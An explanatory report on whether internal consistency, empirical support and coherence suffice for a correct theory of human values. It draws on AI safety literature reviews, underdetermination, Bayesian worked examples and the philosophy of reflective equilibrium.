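# Whether internal consistency and empirical support are enough to give a correct theory of human values

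## The argument and its terms

A theory of human values describes what people value, how those values fit together and how an observer could discover them. Psychologists build such theories from questionnaires in which people rate how much various aims matter to them. Economists mostly start from choices, and neuroscientists look for brain activity that tracks how much the person choosing values an option. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, have also proposed theories. Many of these researchers want to build systems that learn what people value and act on it, and such a system needs some specification of what to learn.

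One way to choose between theories of human values is to compare their credentials. A good theory should have internal consistency, meaning that its claims do not contradict one another, and empirical support, meaning observations or experiments that came out as the theory predicted. A large literature is also reassuring, because many people have had the chance to find the theory's faults. In *Literature Review* (2019), Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger surveyed what AI safety researchers had written about human values. They concluded that these three credentials are not enough to give a correct theory, because incompatible theories could have all of them.

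### The argument in the 2019 review

Turchin and Denkenberger sort the theories mainly by how complicated the description of a person's values has to be and by where values reside. Theories at the simple end give people only two drives, survival and reproduction, while those at the complex end describe values as a matrix that links every concept to a reward. "Internalist" theories place values inside the brain, where they exist whether or not anyone detects them. "Behaviorist" theories hold that values appear only in what people do, such as what they choose or approve.

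Some of the positions directly contradict each other. The blogger Scott Alexander explored the idea that only conscious values should count, while the economist Robin Hanson holds that most declared values are rationalisations that hide a drive for social status people don't recognise in themselves. Gordon Worley ties values to conscious experience and thinks behavioural methods can never fully reveal them, whereas Paul Christiano's proposal drops the idea of values and instead uses the approval a person would give to an action after long thought. Other entries are hardly rival theories. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers no preferred theory, and the entry on Wei Dai is about how teams of humans and AI systems might build further AI safely. There are therefore fewer competing theories than authors, who number 22 in the abstract and 21 in the introduction.

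The argument itself takes up a few sentences of the discussion section. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Several theories of human values are internally consistent.
2. These theories are incompatible, so at most one of them is correct.
3. Where one theory also has experimental support and a large literature, some theory incompatible with it could have as much of both.
4. A set of credentials that incompatible theories can share does not show any of them to be correct.
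5. Therefore internal consistency, experimental support and a large literature do not show a theory of human values to be correct.

The two authors infer a need for "some kind of meta-theory of human values", connected with the methods for learning values. They don't specify its content. Presumably it would state what makes a theory of values correct and how to choose between rival theories. It would also need support other than the three credentials, or the same argument would apply to it.

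Step 3 is the weak one. Turchin and Denkenberger write that alternative theories "could also have such level of support", but they do not show that any two theories do. Their survey does not check each theory for contradictions or compare experimental records. For one entry, Luke Muehlhauser cites more than a dozen studies in which activity in two regions of the primate brain encodes the worth of different goods on a common scale, but the survey gives no comparable list for any rival. Turchin and Denkenberger also add "possible theories" that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet proposed. One would derive all values from evolutionary fitness, and another would have an AI read the psychological literature and pick the best theory of mind. These additions show how easy it is to produce another consistent theory, but they had no experiments of their own behind them, so they are not evidence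 of equal support.

### Three things called consistency

Researchers apply the word "consistency" to theories, questionnaires and people, which causes confusion here. A theory is consistent when its claims do not contradict one another. This is a weak requirement, since a set of unrelated or false claims can meet it. A theory is coherent when its claims also support or explain one another.

Psychologists often use "internal consistency" to mean how far a questionnaire's items agree, for example whether people who endorse one item about tradition also endorse the others. Scale reliability is a less confusing name for this. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which in its standardised form depends on the number of items k and the average correlation r between them: alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 give 0.81, which most psychologists would accept as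 good. Twenty items with the same average correlation give 0.90, though the items are no more alike. A high alpha shows that the items are correlated. It doesn't show whether they measure a value, and it has no bearing on whether the theory behind the questionnaire contradicts itself.

A person's choices are consistent when they fit a single ranking, so someone who prefers apples to pears and pears to plums should also prefer apples to plums. People often fail this test. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, cites experiments by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showing this, and adds that it is far from the most serious problem with treating values as a ranking. Turchin and Denkenberger retell an example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, of someone who does not want to live beyond a hundred but who will want, every year, to survive until the next. A theory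 can report both wishes without contradicting itself, even though the wishes conflict. A theory that forced them into one ranking might well describe the person less accurately.

### One dieter, three theories

Considering one person is the easiest way to see how consistent theories of human values can be incompatible. Suppose a woman craves sugar, keeps to a diet that excludes it, and approves of the diet. One kind of theory identifies her values with what she chooses, a second with what her brain registers as rewarding, and a third with what she approves of on reflection. The differences become clearer if she gives in one evening and eats cake, or if someone offers her a pill that would permanently end the craving.

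| Theory | Her values while she keeps the diet | After the evening of cake | The pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice-based | The diet, ranked above sugar | Sugar ranked above the diet, at least that evening | No verdict until she takes it or refuses it |
| Reward-based | Sugar; the diet at most as a means to other rewards | Unchanged | Removes something she values |
| Approval-based | The diet, and being a person who keeps it; the craving does not count | Unchanged; the evening was a lapse | Removes an obstacle to what she values |

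Each row is internally consistent, and some evidence supports the divisions. Turchin and Denkenberger report a scheme by Sabrina Kavanagh, Erin Linebarger and Nandi Schoots that separates liking, wanting and approving and matches each of the eight possible combinations to a type of behaviour. Sotala draws on the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who found that wanting and liking depend on distinct neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Sotala also describes a task called "Less Is More", in which a child points to one of two trays and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point to the fuller tray even though they understand the rule. A theory that took their choices at face value would imply that they prefer fewer treats.

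A theory is descriptively correct if it is true of how people are in fact motivated. The three theories could all be correct in this sense, because they describe different things: the woman craves sugar, chooses the diet, and approves of it. They conflict when each is taken as an account of her values, because sugar is then a value on one account but not on another. A theory is normatively correct if it is right about which of a person's motives should count as that person's values. Step 2 of the argument is much easier to defend if "correct" means normatively correct.

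### The argument in probabilities

Putting numbers on the argument shows what it establishes and what it assumes. Take two incompatible theories, A and B, and give each a probability of 0.2 before anyone has looked at the data. All other possibilities together get the remaining 0.6. Suppose the data had a probability of 0.8 if A is true, 0.8 if B is true, and 0.2 otherwise. The overall probability of the data is then

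0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44.

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of A is 0.16 / 0.44, or about 0.36. B gets the same, and everything else falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. The chance that one of the two theories is true has risen from 0.4 to 0.73, but the two are still equally probable. A second, independent body of data of the same kind would raise each to 0.46, and a third to 0.49. With more such data, each would approach one half but never pass it. In general, if k incompatible theories are equally probable, none can have a probability above 1/k, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

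The limit holds only if the theories start with equal probabilities. If A starts at 0.3 and B at 0.1, the same data raise them to 0.55 and 0.18. A is then more likely true than false, but it is still three times as probable as B. The experiments did not produce that ratio. It comes from whatever set the starting probabilities, perhaps A's simplicity or its fit with neighbouring sciences.

This matters for the word "could" in step 3. Suppose someone designed B to fit the data, and it starts with a probability of 0.001 while A starts at 0.399. The data then raise A to 0.73 and B to less than 0.002. The mere possibility of a rival therefore barely lowers the probability of the theory we already have. The argument works only if the rival was a serious candidate before the data came in and actually has equal support.

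### Underdetermination and its limits

Philosophers of science call the general problem underdetermination. It arises when the available evidence fits two or more incompatible theories equally well. The physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic argument in 1906. He held that physicists never test a hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction follows only from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments, conditions and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, logic alone doesn't show which of these is wrong. In 1951 W. V. Quine extended the point to knowledge as a whole and concluded that one can hold on to any statement by making drastic enough changes to one's other beliefs.

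Theories of values leave plenty of room for such adjustments. Suppose the dieter eats cake every evening for a year but keeps saying she approves of the diet. A defender of the approval-based theory can blame weakness of will for what she eats, while a defender of the choice-based theory can argue that she only says she approves because she wants to look disciplined. Both keep their theories by changing an assumption about error or sincerity.

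Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied to the general argument in 1991. Predictions depend on auxiliary assumptions and on what scientists can observe, and both of these change. A tie between two theories therefore holds only at a given date, and new instruments or better background knowledge can break it. Laudan and Leplin also denied that a theory draws support only from its own predictions. For example, the theory of continental drift implies both that regions of the earth once had other climates and that old rocks are magnetically aligned differently from recent ones. Evidence about the magnetism supports the theory, and through it the claim about climate, even though that claim alone predicts nothing about magnetism.

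In the numerical example, one separating experiment is enough to break the tie between A and B. If its result has a probability of 0.8 when A is true and 0.2 when B or anything else is true, the probability of A rises from 0.36 to about 0.70, and the probability of B falls from 0.36 to 0.17.

The same reply supports the objection that Turchin and Denkenberger's argument, if sound, would count against every science. Someone could in principle devise a rival to plate tectonics that fits all present observations, and geologists are right not to worry about this. If step 3 requires only a possible rival, the argument shows that theories of values are fallible, which is already accepted of all theories. If it requires an actual rival with equal support, the argument is specific to values, but someone has to produce the rival. Even then, the field would be in the position of many young sciences,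 with a tie that further work may break. The argument needs some reason to think that values are a special case.

### Why values might be different

One such reason lies in the normative sense of "correct". Even if scientists knew everything about the dieter, including every choice she will make, every word she will say and the state of every neuron, two theorists could accept all of it and still disagree about whether sugar is among her values. Laudan and Leplin's reply does not obviously help, since a better instrument would not settle this disagreement. Armstrong has a related theorem that behaviour alone reveals nothing about a person's goals without assumptions about what counts as an error.

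Muehlhauser and Sotala each choose which mental processes to count as values. Muehlhauser distinguishes three valuation systems in the brain: one that plans using a model of the world, one that repeats whatever has worked, and one close to reflex. In Turchin and Denkenberger's summary, he regards only the first as "good". Sotala bases his definition of values on liking rather than wanting, because his intuition is that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. Both may be right, but neither used an experiment to determine which system should be called values. Turchin and Denkenberger also note that people "rather arbitrarily" call one part of the mind's workings values and another part biases.

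Normative questions may have their own evidence, such as regret, which Armstrong suggested treating as a sign of what a person really values. If a dieter regrets eating cake but never regrets dieting, most people would take that as evidence that the dieter values the diet more. Turchin and Denkenberger respond by imagining a "hyper-regret disorder", whose sufferers regret every choice they make, so their regret would carry no information about their values. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand whose regret counts and when, and that decision is also normative.

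The other reason is that there may be no definite answer that is independent of who asks or how. Sotala thinks that a person who works through a series of moral dilemmas might reach different conclusions depending on their order, because settling one dilemma can weaken the intuitions that would have decided the next. He therefore allows that there may be no single correct set of final values. Turchin has argued in a separate essay that values do not exist. By contrast, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy compares human values to the centre of mass of the sun. Nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers still use the concept successfully. However, every sensible way of drawing the sun's boundary gives nearly the same centre, while in the dieter's case the sensible ways of drawing the boundary give opposite answers about sugar.

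### Other standards for a theory of values

If internal consistency and empirical support are not enough, a theory of human values should meet other criteria, and Sotala proposed eight. Four concern correctness: the theory should be psychologically realistic, compatible with individual variation, testable, and integrated with existing theories in related fields. The other four concern usefulness to a system that has to learn values. The theory should be able to represent the full range of things people value, model internal conflicts and desires about desires, model how values change over time, and extend existing values to new situations. Sotala illustrates the last with American law, which once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress and the Supreme Court had to decide what that right had been for.

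The correctness criteria closely resemble the credentials of internal consistency and empirical support. Realism and testability concern empirical support, while integration is coherence with neighbouring fields, which Sotala argues makes a model more likely to be correct. Two rival theories could both meet all four criteria. The usefulness criteria go further. A purely choice-based theory can record that a dieter ate cake but can't represent her wish not to want it, so it fails on internal conflict however well it predicts her purchases. Still, this shows only that the theory is unsuited to a particular purpose, and the failure might not matter to someone with a different one, such as a grocer.

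Sotala applied the list to his own theory, which holds that values are concepts that a person has come to associate with reward and that carry a positive or negative feeling. He acknowledged that the theory was not yet specific enough to make new predictions, so it did not meet his own requirement of testability. He also acknowledged that it would not have predicted the finding that less emotional people tend to make more utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas, and that it did not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

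Another approach relies on the credibility of an established science. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes to define human values as the preferences that evolution gave humans as a social species. This turns one of Turchin and Denkenberger's possible theories into an actual one. The author wants a definition that rests on well-established science, explains why people value what they do, and ideally includes a "theory of errors", an account of when people are wrong about their own values. Evolutionary psychology seems to offer all this. It has journals and textbooks and makes predictions, though it also has persistent critics, and the author concedes that its hypotheses are easier to propose than to test.

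The proposal runs into the same two difficulties. The author says that evolved moral intuitions give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes. They settle clear cases, such as whether an AI should kill everyone, but leave many others open. A great many complete rankings fit these intuitions, so even a finished evolutionary psychology would not single one out. The author also deliberately sets normative questions aside and asks only what human moral intuitions are and why humans have them. This leaves out a standard for deciding which evolved preferences are mistakes, and the dieter's case shows why one is needed. A taste for sugar is a textbook example of an evolved preference, which suggests that it belongs on the list of her values. But the author describes eating sugar to the point of fatal diabetes as maladaptive and "clearly a bad idea", which presupposes such a standard. If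 the standard is reproductive fitness, a deliberate and contented decision to have no children would also be a mistake, and few people would accept that as an account of what they value.

### Measurement without a definition

Much applied work on aligning AI with human values does not choose among these theories. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers in the field. They began with four influential papers on training AI systems from human preferences and feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, ranked these by citations, and kept those that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two team members read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. By their count, 79% of the papers neither define nor describe what they mean by values. Yet 90% treat values as measurable, and 82% use preferences as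 a stand-in for them, typically a rater's judgment of which of two model answers is better.

The sample was bound to include many papers about preferences, because it was drawn from papers citing four that are about learning from human preferences and feedback. The readers also disagreed a good deal. Smart and colleagues report about 85% agreement overall, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines value, the readers agreed in 75% of cases, with a kappa of 0.22. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect agreement, and it runs low when most answers fall on one side, as they did here. On whether values are measurable, agreement was 89% and kappa 0.54. The 90% figure for measurability is therefore more reliable than the 79% figure for papers that don't define value, though even with a sizeable error in the 79%, most papers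 would still have no definition.

A rater's choice between two answers is equally consistent with a theory that treats choices as values and one that treats them as an error-prone sign of what the rater would approve of on reflection. Researchers cannot decide between these theories by collecting more choices unless they first work out where the two predict different choices, and a paper that leaves values undefined does not help with that. Smart and colleagues argue that the field has nonetheless adopted a theory, in which values are individual, static and suited to maximisation, because its methods come from economics. If so, a large literature can rest on a theory that few of its contributors have stated, let alone tested against a rival, and its size is then a poor guide to whether the theory is correct.

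## Reflective equilibrium: coherence as the test

Coherence is a stronger requirement than internal consistency, and some philosophers have thought that enough of it can justify a whole body of beliefs. Reflective equilibrium is the method in ethics that comes closest to making coherence sufficient. A person using it adjusts her particular judgments and general principles until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. If coherence were enough, a person could arrive at a correct theory of her values by making her convictions fit together.

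### How the method works

Nelson Goodman described the procedure in 1955 to explain what justifies a rule of inference in logic. He argued that rules are justified by agreeing with the particular inferences people accept, and that those inferences are justified by agreeing with the rules. People amend a rule if it yields an inference they are unwilling to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle harmless.

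John Rawls brought the procedure into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it "reflective equilibrium". His version starts only from "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He also allowed people to discard judgments in which they have little confidence.

Suppose a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. A man judges that the bystander may turn it, but he is also drawn to the principle that nobody may kill one person to save five. The principle forbids what the judgment permits, so he can't keep both. He could give up the judgment, or he could weaken the principle so that it forbids only using someone's death as the means of saving others. The weaker principle fits his judgment, because the five would be just as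 safe if the side track were empty, so the workman's death isn't the means of saving them. He then considers a case in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. The weaker principle forbids the push. If he already thought that pushing was wrong, he now has a principle that agrees with both judgments and explains why the cases differ.

The man's equilibrium may not last. In a variant by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. That person's death is now the means of saving the five, yet many people still think the bystander may turn the trolley. If the man agrees, he has to revise his principle again or give up a judgment.

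So far this is "narrow" reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to the judgments a person already has and allows only minor corrections. Rawls preferred a "wide" version, which Norman Daniels developed in 1979. In this version the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories on matters such as human psychology, the nature of persons and the role of morality in society. The man in the example would have to ask whether there is a real difference between intending a death and foreseeing it. If he came to doubt that, his principle would lose support even though it still fitted his judgments. Everything is open to revision, including the judgments he started with. No one could carry out the wide version in its pure form, and Rawls himself doubted that a person could ever complete it.

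Whether reflective equilibrium yields a correct theory depends on what the theory is supposed to be correct about. Rawls once wrote that reflective equilibrium "is, if you wish, a kind of psychology". On this reading, it describes a person's moral sense, and the description can be true or false. Daniels treated it as a way to justify moral principles. *Rawls’ Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* argues that this was a departure, because Daniels's account is deliberately non-psychological while Rawls's was partly psychological. In this report's terms, Rawls's version aims at least partly at a descriptively correct theory, and Daniels's at a normatively correct one.

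In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using a process of this general kind to define the goals of a very powerful AI. He called the result "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would try to predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", and had grown up further together. It would act on those wishes only where the predictions were certain enough and mostly agreed across people. "Coherent" here mainly means agreement between people, whereas in reflective equilibrium it means a fit among one person's beliefs. Another difference is that an outside system predicts the result of the reflection, so nobody has to go through it. But both approaches define a person's values by an improved process of reflection rather than by her present wishes, so the main objections to reflective equilibrium also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal.

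### Coherent fictions

Richard Brandt objected to Rawls in 1979 that beliefs can fit together without being true, just as a novel can be free of contradictions, with every event helping to explain the others, and still be fiction. Rawls's method begins with beliefs in which a person has some confidence, but Brandt saw no reason to think that confidence in a moral belief is a sign of its truth. Making such beliefs fit together would then only make a set of unsupported beliefs more coherent.

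In their 2010 paper "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?", Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath imagined someone who judges that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He is informed, calm, disinterested and confident, so his judgment meets Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment. He could then follow the method faultlessly and end with a principle that requires random killing. A defender might add the condition that the starting judgments must themselves be reasonable. Kelly and McGrath replied that the reasonableness of the outcome would then depend heavily on the quality of the starting judgments, as well as on the later search for coherence.

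Defenders reply that the objection applies only to the narrow version. Someone who has tested her views against every serious rival and against psychology and economics has at least something in her favour that an unreflective person lacks. Defenders also argue that no method can guarantee reasonable results from bad starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the believer in random killing to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism, who may follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable findings. They also question where a filter on starting judgments would come from, since it would need standards for good evidence and probably some moral standards, and the reflection was meant to examine both. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* makes this argument and claims that the method is more plausible without even Rawls's weak filter.

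The first of these answers shows that reflection improves on muddled thinking, which Brandt could have accepted, but not that the starting judgments have any connection with the truth. The comparison with the creationist also counts partly against the method. Other scientists can confront him with fossils, whereas the believer in random killing faces only arguments, which he can weigh by his own convictions. Catherine Elgin, who defends the method as a general account of justification, concedes, as seems necessary, that a person's initial commitments must have some tenability of their own, since claims can support one another merely because someone has left out the awkward facts.

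The concession is less of a problem for a theory of one person's values than for a theory of moral truth. The dieter's sincere judgment that she cares more about the diet than about cake is surely some evidence of what she cares about. It is much less obvious that anyone's judgments are evidence about a moral truth independent of all human attitudes.

### What agreement among witnesses proves

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to witnesses who tell the same story without having spoken to each other. Even if none of the witnesses is very reliable, their agreement can make the story probable.

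Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.1, and each report in its favour is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A witness might, for example, make the report with a probability of 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is not. The initial odds are 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. Each independent report multiplies the odds by 1.5, so that after five of them the odds are

(1/9) × 1.5⁵ = 0.84,

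which is a probability of about 0.46. Ten such reports would raise it to about 0.87. Now suppose that four of the five witnesses simply repeated what they had heard from the fifth. The reports agree just as well, but they count only once. The odds are 1.5/9 and the probability is about 0.14. Finally, suppose the witnesses would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1, and the claim stays at 0.1 however many people make it.

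The reports are identical in all three cases, and so is their coherence, but the cases differ in whether the reports are credible and whether they are independent. Lewis likewise thought that agreement could combine low probabilities into a high one, but only if each report had some credibility to begin with.

Moral judgments can easily share a source. A person may have many convictions about loyalty that all come from one parent, just as a large literature can contain many studies that depend on one another. Daniels tried to guard against a related kind of double counting within a single person's beliefs. His "independence constraint" says that the background theories must not rest on the same judgments as the principles they support. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to that effect. She then adds two background theories: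 that nobody should be badly off except through their own choice, and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these support the principle. But if her only reason for denying responsibility was the original conviction, she has counted that conviction twice, and the theories give the principle no additional support.

The constraint guards against honest mistakes, since people rarely know where all their convictions came from. Some critics overlook such mistakes and consider the constraint superfluous, arguing that anyone who invented background theories to suit her judgments would not be following the method anyway. The constraint does not cover shared causes further back, such as an upbringing that shaped both a person's view of justice and her view of free will.

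### More coherence and less probability

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave a different argument in 1994. In their example, a detective has good evidence that a man called Dunnit committed a murder, but a witness reports seeing him far away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, and that the witness saw the twin. The enlarged story is more coherent than the original because the twin removes the conflict, but it is no more likely to be true, because it keeps all the original claims and adds others that must also be true.

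The dieter is a similar case. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that she values her diet above cake and that she ate cake on Friday. These two claims seem to conflict. Adding the claim that she was exhausted on Friday and lost control gives a better explanation. But if this third claim has a probability of 0.6 given the other two, the probability that all three are true is only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A theory of values often gains coherence this way, by adding an assumption about error or weakness to explain a choice that seems to conflict with a person's values.

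Trenton Merricks replied that we usually care about individual beliefs. Learning about the twin makes Dunnit more likely to be guilty, even though the whole story now has more ways to be false. This reply seems right, and it limits what Klein and Warfield showed. A fair test of coherence should compare sets with the same number of claims, supported by reports of the same quality.

In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann compared how probable different sets of claims become after witnesses report them. They assumed that the witnesses report independently, are equally reliable, and are neither perfect nor useless. The sets they compared had the same number of claims and the same initial probability that every claim is true. They proved that, even under these conditions, no measure of coherence based only on the probabilities of the claims can rank all sets of three or more claims so that the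 more coherent set is always more probable after the reports.

Two invented sets of three claims show why. Each set starts with a probability of 0.1 that all three claims are true. In set X, the remaining 0.9 goes to cases in which exactly one claim is true. In set Y, there is a probability of 0.3 that exactly two are true and 0.6 that none are. Let q be the chance of a report if its claim is false, divided by the chance if it is true. After one report for each claim, the probability that all three are true is

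0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9q²) for X, and 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3q + 0.6q³) for Y.

If reports are four times as likely when true, q is 0.25 and X is more probable than Y, at 0.64 against 0.54. If they are only 1.5 times as likely when true, q is 2/3 and Y is slightly more probable, at 0.21 against 0.20. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, that set is less probable at some level of reliability. Ranking the two as equally coherent doesn't solve the problem, because their probabilities differ at almost every level. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that only some pairs of sets can be ranked by coherence.

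Erik Olsson proved a similar result in *Against Coherence* (2005) for an even simpler situation. Two witnesses independently make the same claim. Each is either fully reliable or answers at random, and nobody knows which. The chance that a witness answering at random makes the claim equals the claim's initial probability. Olsson showed that if a coherence measure gives different scores to at least two such situations, the higher score does not always go with the higher probability, even when the witnesses are equally likely to be reliable in both.

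For instance, suppose two witnesses agree on a claim with an initial probability of 0.1, and two others agree on a claim with an initial probability of 0.5. If each witness has an even chance of being reliable, the reports raise the probabilities to 0.93 and 0.90. If the chance is only one in ten, the reports raise them to 0.33 and 0.60, reversing the order. Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence gives agreement on the initially less likely claim the higher score, 10 against 2, even though that claim is still less likely to be true when the witnesses are poor.

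These results are narrower than the title of Olsson's book suggests. They show that we cannot infer how probable a set of beliefs is from its coherence without knowing how credible each belief was separately, which is consistent with independent, credible reports becoming stronger when they agree. The results also cover only measures of coherence that depend on the probabilities of the claims. A defender of reflective equilibrium may reply that explanation and simplicity involve more than probabilities, but she would then need to argue that explanatory fit is evidence of truth where probabilistic fit is not.

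Laurence BonJour once held something close to that idea, arguing in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985) that coherence justifies beliefs about the world. To guard against coherent fictions, he required a system of beliefs to keep absorbing new observations, which people do not choose, and to stay coherent over a long time. He thought that truth was the best explanation of such lasting coherence. He also rejected Lewis's condition, arguing that if enough witnesses agree independently, we should eventually believe them even if none had any credibility at first.

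Michael Huemer pointed out in 1997 that this is false in the witness model. The intuition behind it probably comes from imagining witnesses whose reliability is unknown. But if there is a real chance that a witness is reliable, and no equally likely possibility offsets it, her report already has some credibility. By the end of the 1990s BonJour had given up coherentism, partly for another reason. A person must know what she believes before she can check whether her beliefs cohere. His earlier theory had presumed that she does, and he came to think that coherence could not justify this presumption, since every check of coherence relies on it. He now grounded justification in a person's direct awareness of her own conscious experience.

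### Evolution as a source of agreement

Natural selection may be a reason to think people's starting judgments lack credibility. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss this possibility in relation to which values AI systems should follow. They begin with a thought experiment inspired by Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it whether or not it was true.

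An evolutionary debunking argument has the same structure. Its causal premise is that natural selection did much to shape our values, its epistemic premise is that natural selection does not track moral truth, and its conclusion is that our values are unjustified. In Joyce's version, the human capacity for moral judgment evolved because it fostered cooperation, so we can explain why people make moral judgments without supposing that any of them are true. Sharon Street argues that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if the attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce also matched independent moral facts.

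In the witness model, this corresponds to reports with no credibility. If everybody in a town took Joyce's pill, they would all agree about baobab trees, but their agreement would be worthless as evidence. Evolved attitudes might fit together for a similar reason, since selection could favour feelings about fairness, loyalty and punishment that work well together. Making these attitudes more coherent would only reveal more of the pattern that selection produced.

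The damage a debunking argument does depends on how many judgments it covers. Some arguments are local. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that evolution undermines egoistic values but not impartial benevolence, and François Jaquet targets only our tendency to favour our own species. Local arguments leave other judgments intact, which a person could use to correct the damaged ones. Global arguments, such as Joyce's and Street's, do not. Dale and Saad construct an ambitious global argument which concludes that our values are "deeply, universally, and irremediably mistaken". This is a stronger conclusion than the pill example supports, because a belief from an unreliable source is unjustified but not necessarily false. Dale and Saad regard global arguments as the least plausible kind, since it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many of one's beliefs.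 Other philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine many non-moral beliefs.

A defender of wide reflective equilibrium can accept a good argument against a particular moral judgment and treat it as one more background theory. Singer argued that people recoil from pushing the man off the bridge because violence at close quarters was a danger throughout human evolution, whereas redirecting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. Someone who finds this convincing can give the bridge judgment less weight without abandoning the method. Singer, however, thought a method that could absorb any criticism of itself was nearly empty. Thomas Scanlon accepted part of the charge but replied that the method still rules out declaring any class of judgments justified or worthless in advance. Even so, in Singer's example, the evidence about where the judgment came from changes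 its standing, and the search for coherence only spreads that effect to other beliefs.

Street draws another conclusion from her argument. She gives up moral facts independent of our attitudes and adopts constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield from the attitudes people actually have. If that procedure were reflective equilibrium, its result could not be a fiction, because there would be no separate moral facts for it to misrepresent. A person's values might likewise be whatever she would endorse in equilibrium. This removes Brandt's objection, but it makes it much more important whether she could reach more than one equilibrium.

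### Different starting points, different ends

Critics have objected since the 1970s that there may be more than one reflective equilibrium. People who begin with different judgments may apply the method properly and still disagree. Even one person may be able to reach several equilibria. The man in the trolley example weakened his principle, but he could have dropped his judgment instead, and his later reflections would then have started from a different set of beliefs. Rawls left open whether there is only one equilibrium, allowing that both the initial judgments and the course of reflection might affect the result.

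There is some evidence that the course of reflection matters. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral dilemmas influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. The study tested single judgments, not whole equilibria, so the differences might cancel out or accumulate over a longer process.

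Scanlon responds to disagreement by looking for its source. If two people reach conflicting equilibria, they can compare their starting judgments, the principles they considered and the changes they made, and ask at each point who had the better reason. Following the method conscientiously does not guarantee that a person's principles are justified, so a conflict does not force us to say that both sides are right. If the comparison reveals no fault, Scanlon accepts that two conflicting views may be equally justified. Defenders also suggest that a person who knows that the order of cases can affect their judgments can take this into account, for instance by going through the cases again in reverse.

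This is a reasonable account of justification, since two people can often be justified in holding opposite beliefs. It is less helpful to a theory that defines values by the process. If a woman's values are whatever she would endorse in equilibrium, and she would endorse the diet in one equilibrium and eating cake in another, the definition doesn't settle which she values. The theorist could say that she values only what all her equilibria have in common. Yudkowsky's proposal handles disagreement between people in roughly this way, but the approach works only if the equilibria have a good deal in common.

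### Simulated equilibria

For a long time philosophers had little but examples to go on when they argued about convergence. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned the method into a computer model. A topic in the model is a fixed pool of sentences and their negations, joined by valid arguments. An agent has a set of commitments C, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory T, which is a set of principles from the same pool. A formula scores each combination relative to the commitments C₀ with which she began:

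Z = αA · account(C, T) + αS · systematicity(T) + αF · faithfulness(C | C₀).

Account measures how closely the commitments match what the theory implies. Systematicity is higher when few principles have many implications, and faithfulness is higher when the agent has kept more of her initial commitments. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The agent picks the theory that scores best with her commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory. She repeats these two steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination scores higher and the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else.

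One example has seven sentences. The first implies the third, fourth and fifth and rules out the sixth, while the second implies the fifth, sixth and seventh and rules out the fourth. An agent who starts out accepting sentences three to seven could build her theory on either the first or the second. The two theories conflict but score equally well, so the program chooses between them at random. The same starting point can therefore lead to two incompatible full equilibria, which makes this a simple case of underdetermination.

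Beisbart and colleagues also ran the model from 500 random starting points on this topic. The agent reached the highest possible score in 95% of runs and also ended in full equilibrium in about 71%. When they returned to four illustrative starting points and varied the weights at random, these figures fell to 88% and about 57%. The model shows that the method is precise enough to carry out and often reaches its target. It also shows that some standard disputes have no general answer. For example, whether the method is too conservative depends on the weight given to faithfulness, which philosophers had never specified.

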